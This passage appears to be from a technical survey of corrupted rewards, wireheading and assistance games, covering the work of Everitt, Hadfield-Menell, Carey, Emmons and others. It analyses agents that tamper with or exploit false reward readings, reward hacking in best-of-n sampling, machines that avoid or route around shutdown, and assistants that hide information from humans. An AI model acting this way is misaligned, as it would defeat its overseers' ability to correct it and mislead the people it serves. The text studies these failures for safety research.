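C returns the true reward unchanged in the kitchen, where the sensor works, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Short circuits, software bugs, misled supervisors and agents that hijack their own reward channel are all represented the same way in the model, as states where the observed reward differs from the true one. This is a harder problem than ordinary noise, which a learner can average out over repeated visits, because the shower gives the same wrong reading every time.

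The measure of performance is regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with someone who knows everything about the world:

Reg(π, μ, t) = max G(π′, μ, t) − G(π, μ, t).

Here G(π, μ, t) is the expected total true reward of policy π in world μ over t steps, and the maximum is over all policies π′. The agent knows only that its world belongs to some class, so Everitt and colleagues judge it by its regret in the worst world of that class, divided by t to give the loss per step. A long-run value of 0 means the agent ends up doing as well as the informed policy, and 1 is the worst possible value.

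### Two worlds with the same readings

Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes. In one possible world, the reward for baking is correct, but the shower is really worth 0. In another, people do want the robot in the shower, which is worth 1, and baking is really worth only 0.2. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for 100 steps, it loses 80 in the second world, and if it showers for 100 steps, it loses 80 in the first. If it divides its time equally, it loses 40 in either world, which is the best it can guarantee.

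Everitt and colleagues build such a twin for any world. They reverse the true reward, so that R(s) becomes 1 − R(s), and they change the corruption function to undo the reversal:

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x).

The observed reward in the twin is C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s)), the same as before. A policy that collects G in the original world collects t − G in the twin. Let M be the most that any policy can collect in the original and m the least. The regrets in the two worlds are then

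M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them is half of that or more. This is the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can guarantee regret below half the maximum.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since under those conditions the observed reward has no connection with the true one. The theorem shows that designers have to assume something about how the two are related. The shower example also shows that counting faults is not enough, because each of its two worlds contains exactly one false reading.

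### A learner that wants only the true reward

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier. Designers may know that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where they built the robot. Of the remaining "risky" states, at most q are corrupt. The agent can travel from any state to any other and can stay wherever it likes. High true rewards are common, in the sense that for any δ between 0 and 1 at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them are therefore worth 0.5 or more. (Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but that fails in every example they give. The shower shows 1 and is worth little or nothing.)

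They compare two agents in this setting. Both begin with a prior over the possible worlds and update it by Bayes' rule. One maximises the expected observed reward. The other maximises the expected true reward, so if it concludes that a high reading is probably false, it stays away from that state. The second agent is a value learner, and one would expect it to do better. Yet Everitt and colleagues prove that in some classes of worlds that meet all these conditions, both agents have a long-run regret per step of

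1 − 1/n,

where n is the number of risky states. For ten states this is 0.9.

The proof needs only two corrupt states. Take ten risky states that show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The value learner visits them all, works out which has the highest expected true reward given its prior, and stays there. Suppose it settles on the state that shows 1, which is the best state if all the readings are true. The class also contains a world with the same ten readings in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 is really worth 1. Only those two readings are false, and high true rewards are as common as in the world where every reading is true. The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and collects 0.1 per step for ever, while an informed policy collects 1. A prior that assigns more probability to corruption does not help. If it leads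 the agent to settle on the state that shows 0.7 instead, there is a world with the same readings in which that state is worth 0.1.

The agent fails because it lacks information. It has explored everything, reasons perfectly, and is not trying to raise its sensor reading. It would leave the state at once if it learned that the reading was false, but it cannot learn this from anything it can observe.

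This result, however, is about the worst case. By construction, the value learner does as well as any agent can on average over the worlds in its prior. If it gives the swapped world a tiny probability, and such worlds are that rare, they will seldom reduce its performance. Everitt and colleagues reply that in practice faults do not occur at random. In the shower and boat race examples, the false readings were the ones that attracted the agent. That reply is strongest for the reward maximiser. A value learner with a good prior about where sensors fail could avoid many such places, but someone has to supply that prior, and the learner cannot confirm it from the observed rewards.

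### Occasional faults and permanent ones

Most later theory limits a different quantity, the total amount C by which an adversary may alter the rewards over the whole run. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies repeated choice among K options, each described by d features, against an adversary that sees each choice before it falsifies the reward. Its algorithm achieves a regret over T rounds of about

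√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can avoid a loss of order dC. As long as C grows more slowly than T, the loss per round shrinks to zero. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also proves a regret bound with a term proportional to C, this time for learning from human feedback, and its algorithm needs a valid upper limit on C in advance.

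These guarantees do not help the robot in the shower. The fault there can add 1 to the reward at every step, so C grows as fast as T and the bound allows the maximum loss. The simplest remedy in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) is to take the median of all past readings for a given state and action. This also fails in the shower. If the readings are otherwise exact, the median is correct once most of them are unaltered, but in the shower every reading is altered.

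A designer who knows how the observed reward depends on the true one can correct for permanent faults as well. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, consider automatic checkers that mark a language model's answers as right (1) or wrong (0). If the checker accepts a fraction ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ₁ of right ones, replacing the mark r with

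(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

gives a score with the correct average. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, an accepted answer scores 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 · 1.29 − 0.2 · 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. Cai and colleagues report that their corrections improved training with both artificial and real checker errors. But one pair of rates describes the whole checker. If the checker always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, that kind keeps its score of 1.29, and training will favour it.

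### Learning about a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues point out that no other reading can then contradict an inflated reward from a corrupt state. Their remedy is decoupled feedback. When the agent is in state s, it receives a report about a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The report is either a number, R̂ₛ(s′), or a blank if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. Whether a report can be corrupt now depends on the state in which the agent receives it. The robot may receive false reports about any state while it is in the shower, but if the kitchen is not corrupt, the reports it receives there are accurate, including those about the shower.

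Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. A learner with decoupled feedback receives a report on both states from each state, and both reports are (0, 1). The table shows how many states would have to be corrupt to produce these observations for each possible pair of true rewards.

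| True rewards of the two states | Corrupt states needed, ordinary feedback | Corrupt states needed, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0), which leaves open whether the two states differ in value. The decoupled learner is left with (0, 1) as the only possibility.

The two reports were enough because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt but not which. To guarantee an answer in every case, Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can observe each state s′ from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. When q = 2, the second condition requires at least five observing states. At most two of their reports can be false, so at least three are true and agree with one another. With four observing states, the vote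 could tie.

Under this condition an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time, and the value learner's regret per step falls to zero. The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has received every possible report, which gives a very loose time bound of

4 · D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

steps for |S| states, |A| actions and an expected travel time of at most D between any two states. With 25 states, four actions and D = 5, that is about 330 billion steps. The theorem therefore establishes that the information is sufficient, and leaves the design of an efficient learner to others.

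Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption at all, because each risky state is observed only from itself. Learning from stories does much better, because news reports, novels and fairy tales can describe almost any state and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. If the agent reached a state where every story praised it, the reports it heard in other states would outnumber those stories. Evaluation from a safe place meets the other half of the condition, because the robot returns to the laboratory before a supervisor carefully judges what it did in the bathroom. Everitt and colleagues conclude that both methods can solve the problem of faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions. They place cooperative inverse reinforcement learning between these methods and ordinary reinforcement learning, because a person's actions mostly give information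 about states within easy reach, and they give a two-state example in which it fails. They expect an agent that combines several kinds of evidence to be the safest.

The model leaves out two complications that matter for wireheading. In the model, the agent always knows which state it is in, but the fault that corrupts its reward might also corrupt its information about its state. The corruption function is also fixed, so the limit q has to cover every corrupt state the agent could ever bring about, including those in which it has built a delusion box around itself. Everitt and colleagues list both as open questions.

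### Whether a learner uses the extra evidence

The theorem assumes an ideal reasoner. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models make use of one trustworthy observation. In his game, one of two options earns a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each choice. After four accurate rounds, the reports may flip. A flip means either that the rewarded option has switched or that the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports indefinitely. Nik Khah then added a verified record of one round's true result, equivalent to a single observation from a safe state. If the record matches the scorekeeper's report for that round, the scorekeeper is accurate.

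The large models almost always recognised a false scorekeeper but often rejected an accurate one. When nothing in the game had changed and the record matched the report, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still called the reports false 38 per cent of the time, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 26 per cent of the time. The Qwen model answered perfectly when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the question. The models also made little use of their correct verdicts. In a separate prompt about a new pair of options, the Qwen models followed the scorekeeper's report more than 80 per cent of the time in games where they had correctly identified its reports as reversed.

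Nik Khah had the models answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, and they were far from the strongest available in 2026. A better model with time to reason might do well, since the task takes only one comparison. But a trained system may still draw the wrong conclusion from an added safe observation, and if it wrongly rejected an accurate channel, it would reverse good information.

### When all the sources share an error

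The number 2q counts the places where the agent receives reports, and those reports may not be independent. If one prejudiced author wrote all the stories, hearing them in a hundred rooms would give a hundred reports with the same error. Similarly, if a cleaning robot sweeps the dust under the rug and its evaluators look only at the visible floor, they will give the same wrong judgement wherever the robot hears them, including in the laboratory.

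Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need a different analysis. Their assumption suits faulty sensors because a sensor fault depends on where the agent is and not on what the report is about. A version of the no-free-lunch theorem also applies, since an agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in the same way.

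Designers might try to satisfy the condition by polling several evaluators instead of several states. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how well this works with language models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

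A standard formula turns the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ).

With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the effective number of judges is 2.18, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones. Better weighting of the judges recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy. Kohli chose many items on which people themselves disagree, which lowers the accuracy figures compared with clear cases, but the effective number of judges was also about two on a different task, in which the models compared pairs of answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar loss in another panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

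A designer cannot set q by counting evaluators and guessing that a few will be wrong. On some questions none are wrong and on others all are, and a designer cannot tell which from a unanimous vote. Kohli's nine models were wrong on 9 per cent of the items on which they all agreed.

### Comparing a state with its neighbours

If the agent has only ordinary feedback, an assumption about the true reward itself can allow some cross-checking. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards. The designers supply a distance d between states such that

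|R(x) − R(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair, and corrupt states have to break this rule more severely than any clean state does. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly their readings conflict with the others. It goes down the list and marks each state as corrupt until it reaches one that no longer conflicts with any unmarked state. It then replaces each suspect reading with the lowest reward that the trusted states allow.

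One of Mancuso and colleagues' test worlds is a grid of 25 tiles in which a corner tile shows a reward of 11 but is worth 6. Its neighbours show 7 and 6, so the jump of 4 or 5 over a distance of 1 reveals the corruption. The neighbour worth 7 implies that the corner is worth at least 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be its true value. A standard learning algorithm trained on the displayed rewards went straight to a corrupt corner and collected a true reward of 48. With the correction it collected 64, the same as when trained on the true reward, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes.

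The method depends on the distance the designers choose, and it detects only isolated errors. If a fault raises the readings gradually over a whole region, no single reading stands out. An agent that controls its own sensor could produce such readings, so the method suits accidental faults better than deliberate tampering.

Using the lowest plausible reward also makes sense when a reward is missing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers an agent that can go towards gold bars or in another direction, where it will meet either a snake or something more valuable than gold but can never observe which. Assuming the snake protects the agent best in the worst case. Unlike the robot in the shower, which has a reading and no sign that anything is wrong with it, this agent knows that its reading is missing.

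### Quantilisation

When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can still limit the damage by optimising less hard. Everitt and colleagues adopt quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random, and stays there. A corrupt state with one of the highest observed rewards is therefore no more likely to be picked than any other state on the list.

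The guarantee follows from counting. In the easy environment, at least (1 − δ) · |S| states make the list. At most q of these are corrupt and, in the worst case, worth nothing, while the others are worth at least δ. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ · (1 − q / ((1 − δ) · |S|)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), which limits the long-run regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

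If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

For the ten states above with q = 2, the best threshold is about 0.55, so the agent picks at random among the five states that show 0.6 to 1. If all the readings are correct, it averages 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the best state. In the swapped world, where the state that shows 1 is worth only 0.1, it averages (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62. Its regret there is 0.38, against 0.9 for the value learner. Quantilisation thus gives up a little reward when the readings are correct, but it reduces the large loss that a corrupt reading can cause.

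Random choice does not always have this effect. Everitt and colleagues describe a world with many actions, one of which leads to a clean state with a reward of nearly 1, while all the others lead to a corrupt state that shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always land in the corrupt state. The quantiliser picks a state at random rather than an action, so it chooses the clean one half the time. The same problem arises when the agent cannot stay in one state and must choose among whole policies, because many policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among policies supported by different states, but its guarantee is much weaker and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

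The experiment tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Its last row gives the expected true reward from choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

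| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard reward maximiser) | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax (random choice weighted by value) | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Uniform choice, by calculation | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

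Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did far better with two or four goal tiles, though runs varied widely because each tended to end on either a good tile or the bad one. With a single goal tile, all three thresholds select the same two tiles, so each should average about 0.45, but the average falls to 0.049 at δ = 0.8, the theoretically recommended value. That gap is too large to be chance over 100 runs, and Everitt and colleagues do not explain it. The grid also has too few good tiles to count as an easy environment, so the theorem does not cover it.

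The risk of wireheading depends mainly on the share of high-scoring options that involve tampering. Everitt and colleagues speculate that this share may be small, since tampering may take deliberate effort. In the boat race, the endless loop scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so a slightly lower score threshold would have included many ways to win.

A related problem occurs in language models with best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the failure as a point beyond which more selection lowers the true reward while the score keeps rising, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows accuracy on school mathematics problems rising and then falling in this way. A softer rule draws an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more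 likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this rule on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice, and found only a modest benefit. No single degree of softness was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error. The softer rule still favours the top scores, so it is closer to softmax than to a quantiliser.

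Mild optimisation can also fail if the errors are common among ordinary options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the true reward starts at 0.31. With one faulty score, optimisation raises the true reward to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. With another, even tightly limited optimisation lowers it to 0.04 while the score is 0.87. In the quantiliser's bound, q is then too large a share of the list for random choice to help.

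*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Someone has to supply a set of mostly good actions to choose from and decide how much risk to accept without knowing how large the errors are. Raising the threshold seems to improve performance until the method fails, possibly without warning. A quantilising agent also has no particular reason to keep choosing at random when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

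## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the machine receives no reward signal. It works alongside a person who knows the reward function, and it must infer what that person wants from their actions. Some researchers expected this design to avoid wireheading because the machine has no reward signal to tamper with. But the machine still observes the person through sensors, and Everitt and colleagues constructed a small example in which misreading one action leaves it in the wrong state permanently.

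### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. The method also assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, but doing a task efficiently is a poor way to teach it. Someone teaching the robot would show it where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left on the heating plate.

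In their game, a human and a machine act in the same world. At the start, chance picks a state s and a parameter θ, which determines the reward function. Both players know how likely each θ was, but only the human sees which one came up. At each step both players see the state, choose an action, and see what the other chose. If the human's action is h and the machine's is a, both earn the same reward,

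R(s, h, a; θ),

and the world moves to a new state. The machine cannot see this reward, so it relies on a belief about θ, which it updates after each human action as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and this belief. Finding such a pair is therefore a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see θ. That is still hard, but exponentially easier than the general problem of two players with private information.

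Sharing the reward gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and the machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The machine would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

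### Uncertainty and the off switch

The usual argument for value learning suggests that CIRL should avoid wireheading, because the machine uses its observations only as evidence and so has no reason to falsify them. Everitt and colleagues report that some researchers accepted this argument, while others replied that the machine observes only the human's actions, which are a product of the reward function, and that a fault can corrupt these as easily as it can corrupt a reward.

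The same four researchers who proposed CIRL showed how uncertainty about the reward can make a machine accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a machine with a plan whose value to the human is U. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a rational human lets it proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore improves on the machine's best alternative by

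Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U being 10 and 0.4 to U being −10. The expected value is then 2 if it acts at once and 6 if it waits.

Waiting is useful only if the human's choice is a good guide to U. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε, which is better than acting at once only if ε is below 0.4. A machine that is certain that U is 2 gains nothing by waiting, and loses 2ε if she might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human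 error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

The machine's deference in this game also depends on the human's decision being its only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and decide for itself.

### A corrupt state that the machine never leaves

In the CIRL game, the machine always observes the human's action correctly. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. Their example has two states, s₁ and s₂. From either state, the machine's action a₁ always leads to s₁ and a₂ always leads to s₂. Its third action, w, leaves the decision to the human. In s₁, the machine then stays in s₁ whatever the human does. In s₂, the human can choose h₁, which makes a move to s₁ more likely, or h₂, which makes it less likely. How well h₁ and h₂ work depends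 on a number p that is unknown to the machine.

| Human's action in s₂ | Chance of moving to s₁ | Chance of staying in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 − p | p |
| h₂ | 0.5 − p | 0.5 + p |

The human prefers s₁, and p is 0.5, so she chooses h₁ in s₂, which works half the time. But because s₂ is corrupt, the machine always perceives her action there as h₂. The machine considers two explanations.

| | The human wants to leave s₂ | The human wants to stay in s₂ |
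|---|---|---|
| Value of p | 0.5 | 0 |
| Is s₂ corrupt? | Yes | No |
| Human's real action in s₂ | h₁ | h₂ |
| Action the machine perceives | h₂ | h₂ |
| Chance of moving to s₁ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

The first explanation is that she tries to leave and succeeds half the time, and the second is that she tries to stay and fails half the time. After n rounds of waiting in s₂, both explanations assign the observed sequence of moves a probability of (1/2)ⁿ. Updating by Bayes' rule therefore does not change their relative probabilities, however long the machine watches.

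If the machine initially considers corruption the less likely explanation, it will conclude that she prefers s₂ and always choose a₂. If the preferred state is worth 1 and the other 0, it loses 1 at every step, the maximum possible loss.

The example works only if the machine does not know p. If it knew that p was 0.5, it would also know that h₂ never leads to s₁, so the first move to s₁ after an apparent h₂ would reveal the fault.

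Everitt and colleagues conclude that a highly intelligent CIRL agent may be prone to wireheading, because it may find a corrupt state in which all the evidence indicates a high reward. This is a loose use of "wireheading", since the machine in the example has not interfered with anything and has no motive to do so. The example therefore supports CIRL's defenders on motive, and its critics on whether the machine ends up doing what the human wants. Only s₂ provides any information about which state is better. Without a second source of evidence, the example does not meet the requirement of a safe observing state or more than 2q observing states.

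### Objections to the example

One objection is that the machine can move from s₁ to s₂ but the human cannot. If she could, she would choose not to, and the machine would observe this correctly because s₁ is not corrupt. However, restricting the machine to the human's moves would not solve the problem in general, because the machine could still enter s₂ by chance. The example still works if the machine can then stay there and the human's behaviour in s₁ does not show which state she prefers.

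A consistently misread action is at least plausible, even if it seems contrived, because researchers can make small changes to an image that cause a neural network to misclassify it. The problem can also arise with perfect sensors if drugs or propaganda make the human act against her own preferences in s₂, or if a simple program takes her place there and the machine cannot tell the difference. The sensor version has the advantage of showing that the machine can go wrong even with a perfectly rational human.

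A designer might require several independent sources before the machine relies on its estimate of a state. This would help against a single corrupt state, but one could replace s₂ with a cluster of corrupt states whose evidence agrees.

The theory of CIRL suggests a better answer, which is for the human and the machine to agree on a code beforehand. In s₁ the human's two actions have the same effect and the machine perceives both correctly, so she could use h₁ there to mean that she prefers to be in s₁, and would lose nothing by doing so. The example therefore works against a machine that interprets actions only by their direct effects, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does, but not against every optimal pair of players. Less arbitrary teaching does appear in solved games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan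 and colleagues (2018) found that the human's optimal behaviour was to teach and that the machine interpreted it as teaching. But real people are unlikely to have agreed on a code to deal with a fault that nobody has noticed, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves say that programming both players to follow a coordinated policy is infeasible in reality.

### When the machine's model is wrong

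A machine can also ignore good evidence because its designers made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a game in which the human recommends actions and the machine decides whether to follow them. The machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The machine assigns zero probability to such an error.

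A machine with the error values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risk whatever the human recommends. In the 5 per cent of cases where it has the error and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which reduces the average by 2.5. Even if every other case paid 2, the highest possible amount, the average would be

0.95 · 2 − 0.05 · 50 = −0.6.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, before the risky option produces its outcome. This does not help, because the faulty machine compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on. The machine in the off-switch game deferred because U could be positive or negative, but here every value the machine considers possible is positive, so the human's order cannot change its decision.

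The result is much better if the machine has to obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations. The human first recommends the safe option, then orders a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 if the machine works properly and 0 if it does not, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can get around the point where she can give the order, it does so to avoid being shut down.

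Carey tries to remove this incentive by changing the rewards. With a reward of 100 for shutting down, even a working machine shuts down and does nothing useful. Another option is to make the shutdown reward equal to the machine's expected reward from continuing. The machine then accepts shutdown if the detour lowers its reward by 0.01, but takes the detour if that raises its reward by 0.01.

Another of Carey's examples resembles the misread action in s₂. The human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the machine's model treats the two as one, and the machine always carries out the worse one. One proposed safeguard has the machine obey for a trial period and then act on its own judgement only if its model predicted the human accurately. The machine passes this test because its model includes only one action, so the prediction is always correct. It then carries out the worse action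 forever, which means it will never shut down if shutting down was the better action.

The probabilities and payoffs are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are, but the example shows that uncertainty protects only against the mistakes it covers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an agent that is overconfident about its reward estimates will be difficult to correct. Carey replies that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter to be safe in this way, and that full Bayesian reasoning on that scale is intractable. A wrong assumption about how rationally people act can cause similar problems. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL.

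### When an optimal assistant hides information

The machine may interfere with what the human sees even if its sensors and model work perfectly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games, another name for CIRL games, in which neither player necessarily sees the whole state. In the paper, an action is interfering if it gives the human less information than another available action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. An assistant can have three reasons to take such an action even when it shares the human's reward function exactly.

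The first reason for an assistant to interfere with a human's observations is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a human wants to install one of ten versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her system, but it can only tell her by removing entries from the list she sees, so its best option is to hide the incompatible versions. Each removal by itself destroys information, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she learns more from the shortened list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by single actions from interference by a whole policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of human and assistant policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere. Even single interfering actions are unnecessary if the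 assistant has no private information or can send the human messages freely.

The second reason for the assistant to distort what the human sees is to learn what she wants. In one example, she has to choose between two computers of different brands, both with ordinary processors (CPUs). She cares little about the brand but a lot about whether a machine is built around a CPU or a graphics processor (GPU). The assistant does not know which type she prefers, and will later have to choose between the two types for her. If it makes one of the computers look like a GPU machine, her choice will reveal her preference. This assumes that she simply picks the option she likes best. The incentive disappears if she uses her choice as a code, or if she and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions.

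This second case is the most relevant to wireheading because the assistant manipulates the process that produces its evidence about the reward. It does so to make the evidence more informative. Uncertainty about the reward thus removes the incentive to tamper to get a favourable but false answer, but it can create an incentive to tamper to get a useful answer that an honest presentation would not produce.

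The third reason is to help a human who makes mistakes. Suppose that one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of noisy choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected value. With the summary, she chooses between 4 and 0, and gets

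4 · e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

on average. With the manual she chooses between 1 and 0 half the time, when she often errs, and between 7 and 0 the other half. Her average is then about 3.86, so the assistant does better by giving her the summary.

In a simulation, Emmons and colleagues had a human choose among five products, each with one attribute visible to her and another that the assistant might see. The assistant could hide the first attribute of some products from her, which steered her away from them. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more products it should hide. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, in effect making the choice for her.

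All these results assume that the assistant has the right reward function. An assistant with the wrong one could use the same methods for the wrong ends, and someone who saw only the shortened list might not be able to tell the difference. Free communication would remove much of the problem in theory, but Emmons and colleagues point out that communicating takes people time and that people and machines may misunderstand each other. They suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

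Their model does not resolve the problem of a corrupt observation. The assistant's view can be incomplete or noisy, but the probabilities of its observations are part of the known rules of the game. One could model the fault in s₂ as a hidden feature of the world, but if both explanations still predicted the same data, an optimal assistant would have to rely on its prior, as before.

### Larger assistance games

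Shah and colleagues made the general case for this approach in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Emmons and colleagues cite its point that teaching by the human and learning by the assistant emerge as optimal solutions without anyone specifying them as goals. They also note that its definition of the game allows incomplete observation, but Shah and colleagues did not study the consequences.

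For years, the main practical objection was that these games were too hard to solve. Malik and colleagues reduced the computation by an exponential factor by exploiting the human's knowledge of everything the machine does not know, and their method no longer needs to assume that the human is rational. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. If such an assistant misread an action, it would have no other kind of evidence to check its reading against.

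In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved a much larger game. An assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without being shown the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. A correct change to a block adds 1 to the reward and an incorrect one subtracts 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly learned to help, probably because it had to learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next action, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose what to do.

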